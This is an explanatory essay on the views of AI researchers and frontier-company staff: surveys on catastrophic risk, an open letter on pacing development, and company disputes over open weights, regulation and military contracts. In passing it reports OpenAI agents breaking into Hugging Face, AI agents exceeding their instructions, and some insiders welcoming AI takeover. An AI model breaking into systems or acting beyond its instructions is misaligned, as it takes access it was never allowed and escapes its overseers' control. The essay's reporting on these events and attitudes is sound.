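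Respondents did share some views. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time. But 43% also called catastrophic risks overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements about catastrophic risks. The two statements are compatible, so a large majority for "concern" can include people with very different estimates of the risk.

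In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 did. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because too many of the questions seemed to be written from a "doomer" perspective. If many others declined for the same reason, the estimates will be too high.

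In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) believe it is the largest survey of its kind (*What are AI researchers worried about?*). The main question was open-ended and asked what worried respondents most about AI. Karanam, a member of the team, took the answers to suggest that researchers are not concerned about an existential threat (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

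This finding and AI Impacts' could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. That person would look worried in one survey and unworried in the other. The difference may also depend on who wrote the questions. AI Impacts has studied existential risk for years, while the UCL team included Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the industry's focus on future AI.

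UCL's first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "diverse and divergent views" as its first finding. According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. So belief in AGI tends to go with optimism in the field at large, though among insiders who speak in public it often goes with fear as well.

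Leaders in AI safety are far more alarmed than the average researcher. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for such leaders, agreed to publish their answers to a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. The survey defined AGI as a system that could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people.

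They agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. The middle half of their dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036, while their estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the dates for full automation of jobs ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a harder target than 90% automation, and the AI Impacts respondents answered more than two years earlier, but the difference in spread is still large.

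The summit's organisers chose people who already worked on existential risk, so a high average was almost guaranteed. These 59 people are also not a sample of developers' staff, but their views are relevant because the companies' safety teams recruit from the same circles. One respondent thought that most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the companies, and considered this fine but not enough.

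### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. A copy saved on GitHub that day lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A few came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names.

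The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They do not ask any company to slow down now.

For *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) spoke to outsiders who interpreted the letter differently. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, saw a "strong consensus" among bitter rivals and thought the public should take it as a warning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to pause but did not want a pause. Both may be right, since the consensus is about having that option.

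About 10% of Anthropic's staff and 7% of OpenAI's had signed on the day of publication. These estimates divide the number of signatories by each company's headcount. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and OpenAI had roughly 4,500, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in mid-July.

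Both shares are rough estimates. Anthropic was growing fast, from about 940 people at the end of 2024, so it probably had fewer than 5,300 in July, which would make its true share somewhat higher. OpenAI's share may be lower, because Fortune (2026) reported that it already had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach about 8,000. The same calculation would be meaningless for Google and Meta, since most of their employees don't work on frontier AI.

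These percentages also do not measure support for the letter. Someone who did not sign may oppose it, think it too weak, never have seen it, or avoid public statements. If 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, the share who agree with the letter could be anything from about 10% to nearly everyone. The gap between 10% and 7% could be due to who passed the letter around, so it does not show that people at Anthropic worry more.

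The signatories were all willing to put their name, or at least their employer's name, to the same text, but the public comments that 70 of them left show how much they disagreed. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned in advance.

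The signatories disagreed just as much about the risk itself. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought that the most likely outcomes were good but that the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Although both signed, they might well give very different numbers if a survey asked for their p(doom).

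Some people signed partly so that others would see them sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in rival companies and in China saw that the others wanted to slow down too. Staff at Google and OpenAI gave a similar reason for signing another open letter, about limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wanted to create "shared understanding" because pressure on the companies works only if nobody knows where the others stand. Such letters may be a good remedy for pluralistic ignorance, since they show doubters that they are not alone. But they are worse measures of opinion for the same reason, because people sign to influence others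 as well as to report a belief.

Signing this letter also took little courage. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Amodei's name was near the top of the list of signatories. The letter therefore cannot show what staff would say against their employer's wishes. Some of the 267 people who signed anonymously may have been nervous anyway, though they might have worried more about strangers online than about their managers.

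Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger are both on the list. Six weeks later, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest, while Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI might kill everyone but kept his job.

### Political views

Political similarity and agreement about AI need separate evidence, because people who vote alike may disagree about AI. American campaigns have to ask anyone who gives more than $200 who their employer is, so journalists can add up donations by company. In 2020, Wired did this for six large technology companies, including Google's parent and Facebook (now Meta), and found that their employees had given nearly 20 times as much to Joe Biden as to Donald Trump.

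That figure is lopsided, but it covers lawyers and advertising staff as well as AI researchers, and it leaves out everyone who gave little or nothing. Dollar totals can also mislead. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. A gift that size could easily outweigh everything their colleagues gave and make a mostly Democratic workforce look Republican. Counting donors would be a better guide than counting dollars, though it would still miss non-citizens without permanent residence, who can't legally donate.

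Donations are also weak evidence of people's views on particular policies. In a 2019 study, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein asked technology entrepreneurs directly about their policy views. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution and were liberal on social issues and globalisation, but they opposed regulation. Broockman and colleagues found this combination to be rare among other economic elites.

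More than a thousand employees of AI developers have asked the US government to help build a way to slow the technology down, even though that result might suggest they would resist government control of AI. In a comment on the letter, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic went further and asked for binding regulation now. Others had misgivings that Broockman's entrepreneurs might share. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology. Employees may think differently from founders, and someone who dislikes labour law may still want rules for a technology that they think could kill them. It would therefore be unwise to infer what staff think about AI from their party or their views on regulation in general.

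### Which beliefs set them apart?

The clearest shared belief is that AI may soon be able to automate AI research. The insiders that Field and colleagues interviewed treated this as a real possibility, and over a thousand employees signed a letter that assumes it. Most also seem to accept that it could go badly wrong. According to Axios, the letter's signatories also agree that no company can realistically slow down alone. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether the current pace is already too fast, and how far to trust governments with the problem.

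Other AI researchers mostly agree that catastrophic risks deserve some concern, but they are more sceptical about explosive progress and less used to discussing it. That gap may have narrowed since AI Impacts and the UCL team collected their answers in 2023 and 2024, because AI systems have improved enormously since then. The answers don't show whether the developers were right to believe in fast progress sooner.

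The public differs from AI researchers mainly in expecting less benefit from AI. In the UCL survey, 54% of researchers expected more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*. The two groups were much closer on present harms. 77% of researchers and 68% of the public thought that AI makes misinformation worse, while 65% of researchers and 71% of the public objected to companies using personal data without consent. Tech Brew reports that people who work in the AI industry were also only slightly more willing than the public to let companies train on anything publicly available (25% compared with 20%).

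If frontier staff share Schmidt's premise that AI will bring unprecedented benefits, they probably expect more from it than the public does, and many of them fear it more than other researchers do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm after millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. But those who post about the odds of catastrophe chose to speak, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues would put the odds below 1%.

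Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, found the two companies different. In the resignation post, which TechSpot quotes, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them but believe that they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon also thought that senior employees were more worried than others. This is the impression of one person who had just quit in protest. But if it is accurate, an average over all frontier developers would hide differences between companies and between decision-makers and the people who work for them.

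## What do the companies and founders disagree about, and does location explain it?

People who share a belief in fast progress can still make opposite decisions. In 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public over how dangerous AI is, whether to publish model weights, how governments should regulate AI, and what militaries should be allowed to do with it. Many of these disputes were between Bay Area companies, which makes it harder to explain developers' views by their location.

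### How dangerous is it?

Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Musk at about 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. LeCun thinks any such number is a wild guess, and that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Arthur Mensch, who runs the Paris company Mistral AI, is at least as dismissive. He has said that he doesn't believe in AGI because he is "a strong atheist" (Hogg 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). In a radio interview reported in ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he said that AI is still software, which its operators can disconnect. He blamed poor design and supervision for recent cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions.

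The American leaders moved closer to agreement in September 2026. Amodei called for slower development, and Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, writing in a post quoted in The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that pacing AI did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubted that any company had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

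By then, Pachocki's employer, OpenAI, had paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mensch's response to the American debate was that talk of safety had covered up his rivals' carelessness and that Mistral would not slow down, according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). OpenAI would have had good reason to stop and investigate its own agents even if nobody there feared extinction, so the difference between the companies may not come from their beliefs about risk.

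Companies also differ in how much they talk about danger. The Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in what the companies and their chief executives published in the first half of 2026. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports 5 such words per 1,000 for Anthropic and 0.6 for OpenAI. That is a big gap between near neighbours, though the count measures what they chose to discuss and may be weak evidence of what they privately expect.

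A less familiar disagreement is about whether losing control to AI would be bad. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at frontier developers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that some influential people in AI don't care whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer that AIs take over. One of them was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun did not think most people at the companies believe this. But a survey of p(doom) alone could miss the disagreement, because two people might assign the same probability to an AI takeover even if one dreads it and the other welcomes it.

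### Who should hold the weights?

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. By early August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them is dangerous in itself. They also argued that open weights allow many people to look for faults and develop safeguards.

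Amodei refused to sign. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever having wanted a ban. He objected to the assumption that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defending a population takes years even in the best case. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release. Amodei therefore wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

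Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies as sceptical. OpenAI's leaders probably did not change their minds about the safety of open weights in a few days. They may have found the letter mild enough to sign, or not wanted to be left out, so their signature is poor evidence of what they believe.

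The clearest difference in decisions is between Meta and Anthropic, over whether to release model weights. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg argued at the time that the biggest risk from AI is one entity having too much control. Anthropic sells access to Claude but does not release its weights.

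But Meta had not always acted on Zuckerberg's argument. In April it had launched its flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving weights away and undercuts rivals who charge. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving away their main product if they released their weights. Most of the parties hold the opinion that suits their business, and it is hard to tell whether the opinion or the business interest came first. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it signed a letter against restrictions that might have protected it from competitors. But it also had reason to please the White House, which supports open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

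### Regulation, and the money spent on it

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis roughly agree on what regulation should look like. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that can limit access to the most dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differ on how strict the body should be. Amodei wants one like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Altman's proposal as a less prescriptive forum for setting standards. TechRound reports that Hassabis has called for a technical body that would update its standards every quarter.

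Their colleagues and investors have nevertheless paid for opposing election campaigns. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose funders include Amodei, spent more than $63 million. The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Bores lost after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

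Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. In an announcement quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the gift can be used only to educate the public about AI policy.

OpenAI also supports regulation, but its president and some of its employees have funded opposing groups. The article on Lieu's site quotes a co-founder of Public First as saying that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated to the group. In September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules, and for state laws until Congress passes some. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given money to Leading the Future, which seeks to weaken the kind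 of law that Public First defends. He backed out of giving its network another $25 million that same month, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, criticised the company for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous developer. Only the Commerce Secretary could have asked for a halt to training, and only by proving to a court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin understood why Anthropic would not want to give a hostile administration broad powers over it, but thought the obvious answer was to leave those powers with the states. Anthropic has promised to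 rewrite the part about state laws, though apparently without letting states halt training themselves.

### What may an army do with it?

Anthropic was a willing supplier to the US military before it fell out with the Pentagon. By its own account, it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, in June 2024. In contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights. When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to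 classified work by 1 May.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted the clause about lawful purposes but reportedly negotiated limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had refused. The University of Oxford (2026) notes that the contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check how firm those limits are. OpenAI claimed that its deal had more safeguards than Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* explains that OpenAI relied less on a written usage policy than on controlling how it deployed its models, with its own security-cleared staff working alongside officials.

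The two companies therefore made different decisions, although their leaders said they wanted nearly the same limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's position beforehand and that many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting it. The companies differed on how much assurance they needed from the customer. A survey of their staff about autonomous weapons might have found almost no difference, and would not have helped predict which company would sign.

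The consequences of refusing were serious and are still uncertain. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but at the end of September a federal appeals court upheld a second supply chain risk designation, made under a different law. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Companies that began as quarrels

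Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. Amodei says they had developed strong convictions about what would happen as models grew and what risks this would bring. LeCun, however, said in November 2026 that Amodei left because "he wasn't going to have control", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. LeCun never worked at OpenAI and has been arguing with Amodei for years, so his statement is weak evidence of what happened there. The two explanations are also compatible, because someone who believes that a technology could be catastrophic, and that most people will handle it badly, has an obvious reason to want control of it.

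Like Anthropic, several other AI companies were started by people who had left an existing one. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence. Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with its other leaders and later started xAI. LeCun left Meta after losing an argument about research. Each departure added a company with its own priorities, but it may also have left people on both sides talking to fewer people who disagreed with them.

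Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 employees are very worried about AI and the other 70 are not. Two employees picked at random have about a 42% chance of disagreeing. Then 20 of the worried employees leave to start a rival. The old company now has 10 worried employees out of 80, and the chance of disagreement falls to about 22%. At the new company, everyone agrees. The industry contains the same opinions as before, but people who disagree are less likely to be in the same meeting. Each company has also become more like the Colorado discussion groups, whose members started out leaning the same way and ended up leaning further.

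In practice, people have not sorted completely into companies that share their views. At least 330 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter more than five years after Anthropic's founders left. New hires may also restore some of the variety of views lost when people leave.

The founders of a breakaway company also tend to keep their old employer's assumptions. When Amodei's group left OpenAI, both they and the people who stayed believed strongly in scaling. The departure resulted in two companies with different attitudes to risk but the same theory of how to build AI. LeCun's new company is a better example of a split over the theory itself.

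Differences between companies are useful if customers, regulators or rivals can compare two approaches and learn which works. They give much less protection when one company's decision determines the outcome for everyone. If a single developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a virus, it hardly matters that the others withheld theirs.

### London, Paris and China

Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same city and Meta is a short drive away, yet the three companies have disagreed about regulation, contracts and the release of model weights. Their location cannot explain these differences, but it might explain what they have in common. Testing that requires comparing them with developers elsewhere.

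Hassabis kept DeepMind in London after Google bought it in 2014. At a public event there, he said that the people who make AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S.", because it will affect the whole world, as Ahmed reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (2026). He wants a more global debate about the technology's use and ethics. His argument for more than one centre of thinking is sensible, but so far the views in London have been much like those in San Francisco. Hassabis expects AGI, and considers getting it "safely over the line" more important than the commercial race. According to Capacity, he and Amodei called for a US-led coalition to shape the rules at the G7 summit in June 2026.

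The similarity may mean that well-informed people reach the same conclusions wherever they live, or it may equally be a result of Google's ownership of DeepMind. A third possibility is that some of the San Francisco consensus came from London, where Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, already convinced that AI would transform the world. OpenAI was not founded until 2015.

Mistral seems to fit the geographical theory better, but commercial interests may explain the views of its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, more than location does. Mensch rejects the whole idea of AGI and thinks the main danger is that two or three companies will control the technology. He also worries that Europe would have to import it from America. But Zuckerberg makes much the same complaint about concentration from Menlo Park, and Mensch himself worked at a frontier lab. He spent almost three years at DeepMind's Paris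 office before co-founding Mistral in 2023, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*. Mistral is smaller and trying to catch up, so it benefits if regulators worry about monopoly rather than extinction.

That explanation also fits how Mistral releases its models. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) describes open models as the company's way of competing with richer rivals, though Mistral has kept some models closed. Its attitude to military work is fairly ordinary. Gizmodo reports that France has signed a deal for its armed forces to use Mistral's models.

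Chinese developers differ most from those in San Francisco in what they release. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published the weights of powerful models, although Alibaba kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed. Their beliefs are harder to compare. After weeks of interviews in China, Sun described the attitude there as "techno-determinist pragmatism", meaning that people accept AI as inevitable and try to use it, but aren't necessarily optimistic about it. This is a journalist's impression of a whole country, so we can't infer from it what the head of DeepSeek thinks about the risk of human extinction from AI.

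It is also unclear whether location explains why Chinese companies publish weights. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and a company that cannot offer the best model may win users by offering a free one. Meta has done this from California. It also switched from open to closed releases and partly back while its headquarters stayed there, which suggests that a company's commercial position affects its release policy at least as much as its location does.

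Published safety policies do not divide neatly by region either. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign, though DeepSeek and Alibaba joined a similar set of Chinese commitments that December. When the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, Mistral, which is based in Paris, signed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are based in the Bay Area. Meta, also based in the Bay Area, refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

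None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of geography, because so much else varies with it. DeepMind has an American owner. Mistral is subject to European law, and says it trained its latest model with a fraction of the computing power that some competitors used. Chinese developers work under a government that can punish them for what they say, so their public statements may not reflect their opinions. Researchers also choose where to live. If people who expect AGI soon move to San Francisco to build it, that view will be common there even if living in the city doesn't change what people think.

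A better test would compare people who do similar work for the same employer in different cities. Google DeepMind, for example, has researchers in London and California who work under the same safety framework, and it could ask them all the same questions anonymously. Any difference in their answers might still arise because people with different views chose different offices. Surveying people before and after a transfer would help, although those who volunteer to move may already be leaning towards the views common in their new location.

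## How do people in the industry come to share views?

Someone who wants to build the most capable AI models will probably have to move to the Bay Area, or work for a company with an office there. They may already have spent years reading about AI risk on internet forums. Once they join, the company pays them partly in shares and restricts what they can say about their work, and they may consult the same AI model as their colleagues. All of this could make people's views more alike. Researchers have measured some of these influences, insiders have reported others, and the rest are only plausible.

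### Jobs, money and offices

The Bay Area has more AI workers than any other part of North America, but its share is smaller than its reputation suggests. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) counts 98,699 people with AI skills there in June 2026, about 13% of the 751,000 in the United States and Canada. New York had 67,949. Brookings finds that AI work is beginning to spread across the United States, though San Francisco and San Jose remain far ahead.

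The property company CBRE took the counts in *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) from LinkedIn. According to *The State of AI*, such counts treat an existing worker who adds AI to a profile like a new hire. Such counts also include people who build fraud detectors for banks, so they are a poor guide to where the few thousand people who train frontier models live.

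Investment is much more concentrated. AI companies worldwide raised $211 billion in 2025 (Çelebi, 2026, *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025*). According to TechBriefly (2026), Bay Area companies raised $126 billion of that, or about 60%, in only 22% of the deals. A few of them raised enormous sums.

The pattern became more extreme in 2026. By August, California companies had raised $366 billion in venture capital, three times as much as companies in all other states combined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of that $366 billion. California's other companies raised about $183 billion, still one and a half times the total for all other states. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone raised $65 billion of California's $108.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times'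 *Billionaire exodus?* (2026).

Founders with unusual ideas about AI may have to persuade investors who have already invested heavily in the usual ones. Some succeed. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

People at these companies also spend a lot of time together in person. In April 2026, only 7% of tech job postings in the Bay Area were for remote work, down from 24% in mid-2022. Colin Yasukochi of CBRE said that AI staff are in the office at least four days a week and often five or six, according to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*. Colleagues who spend such long hours together hear mostly the same arguments, though they don't have to agree with each other.

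### Changing employers without leaving the circle

When researchers leave one frontier developer, they often join another. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

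Many of the engineers who move between AI companies go to Anthropic. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic was much smaller than either company at the time and had fewer people to lose, which may explain part of the gap.

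New AI companies draw on the same pool of people as established ones. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, took about 20 OpenAI employees with her to Thinking Machines. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that within a year of the company's founding, one co-founder had gone back to Meta and two others were returning to OpenAI. If two companies have exchanged staff for years, their agreement on a forecast is weaker evidence for it than agreement between unconnected companies would be.

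Chinese companies are largely outside this exchange of staff. Fortune (2026) notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete for the same talent, yet they too have built competitive language models. So the exchange of staff cannot be the only reason companies choose the same technical approach, although Chinese engineers can still read American papers and study American models.

Rapid growth might also dilute any views that longer-serving employees share. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by about 97%. A workforce that grows by 152% in a year becomes 2.52 times as large, so at least 60% of its members at the end of the year are new. At OpenAI's rate, about half are. Whether these newcomers bring different opinions depends on who applies and who is hired.

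### Who applies, who gets in and who stays

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers pick applicants who resemble the existing staff, and people who don't fit in leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe this as a cycle that makes an organisation's members more psychologically similar.

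A small invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that one in ten qualified engineers expects AGI within five years, so there is one believer for every nine others, and that nobody changes their mind. If believers are five times as likely to apply to a certain company, it gets five believers for every nine other applicants. If interviewers are twice as likely to hire a believer, the company hires ten believers for every nine others. Suppose that after three years, 80% of the believers are still there but only 50% of the others. The ratio is now 8 to 4.5, so 64% of those who remain are believers, compared with 10% of the profession.

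Psychologists have found only moderate support for Schneider's model. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, studied about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found statistically significant differences in personality between organisations. But in a sample that large, even small differences are statistically significant. Researchers later repeated the test and found fairly low agreement in personality within organisations (10–39%) and more within industries (30–63%).

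*Do People Make the Place?* describes another test, which followed people who had job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs measured. The model also predicts that organisations become more uniform over time, but *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* notes that researchers had not tested critical parts of that prediction.

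All of these studies concern personality. Beliefs about AI might sort people more effectively, because applicants can learn a company's views on AGI much more easily than they can learn how conscientious its managers are.

Individual cases fit each part of the model. Matthew Khoriaty turned down an Amazon job that paid nearly $200,000 a year, about three times as much as his safety fellowship, and told Marketplace that "the world is at risk". Someone who thought AGI was a century away would probably not have made that choice. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it is much easier to deal with someone he already knows than with "a random person from the internet". A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and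 were suddenly asked to build products for Google. Some of the more research-minded staff have since left.

These are anecdotes, and only Khoriaty's is clearly about a belief. To measure selection, a company would have to survey recruits' views on their first day and again a year later. If those views were already similar on the first day, selection would explain more of the similarity than anything that happened afterwards.

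Agreement that comes from selection can be well founded. If the people who expected fast progress in 2020 understood the evidence better than others did, a company that attracted them gained better forecasters. But it also had fewer people who would notice if those forecasters started to expect too much progress.

### The AI safety community

Many people in AI safety encountered its ideas before they had a job. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how this happens in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

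The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, and follows forum debates about the future of humanity. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where the community forms: its forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. These could plausibly reinforce each other. Career advisers tell students which jobs matter most, forecasters say how little time is left, and researchers and prize organisers suggest which problems are worth solving. Members then take what they have learned into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

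The study describes how a set of beliefs spreads, and true beliefs could spread the same way. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than, for example, climate science, which also has student clubs, prizes and worried forecasters. They also didn't measure what newcomers believed before and after joining, so the paper doesn't show how much these channels changed anyone's mind. It is good evidence that the channels exist, but it doesn't show how many people at frontier developers came through them.

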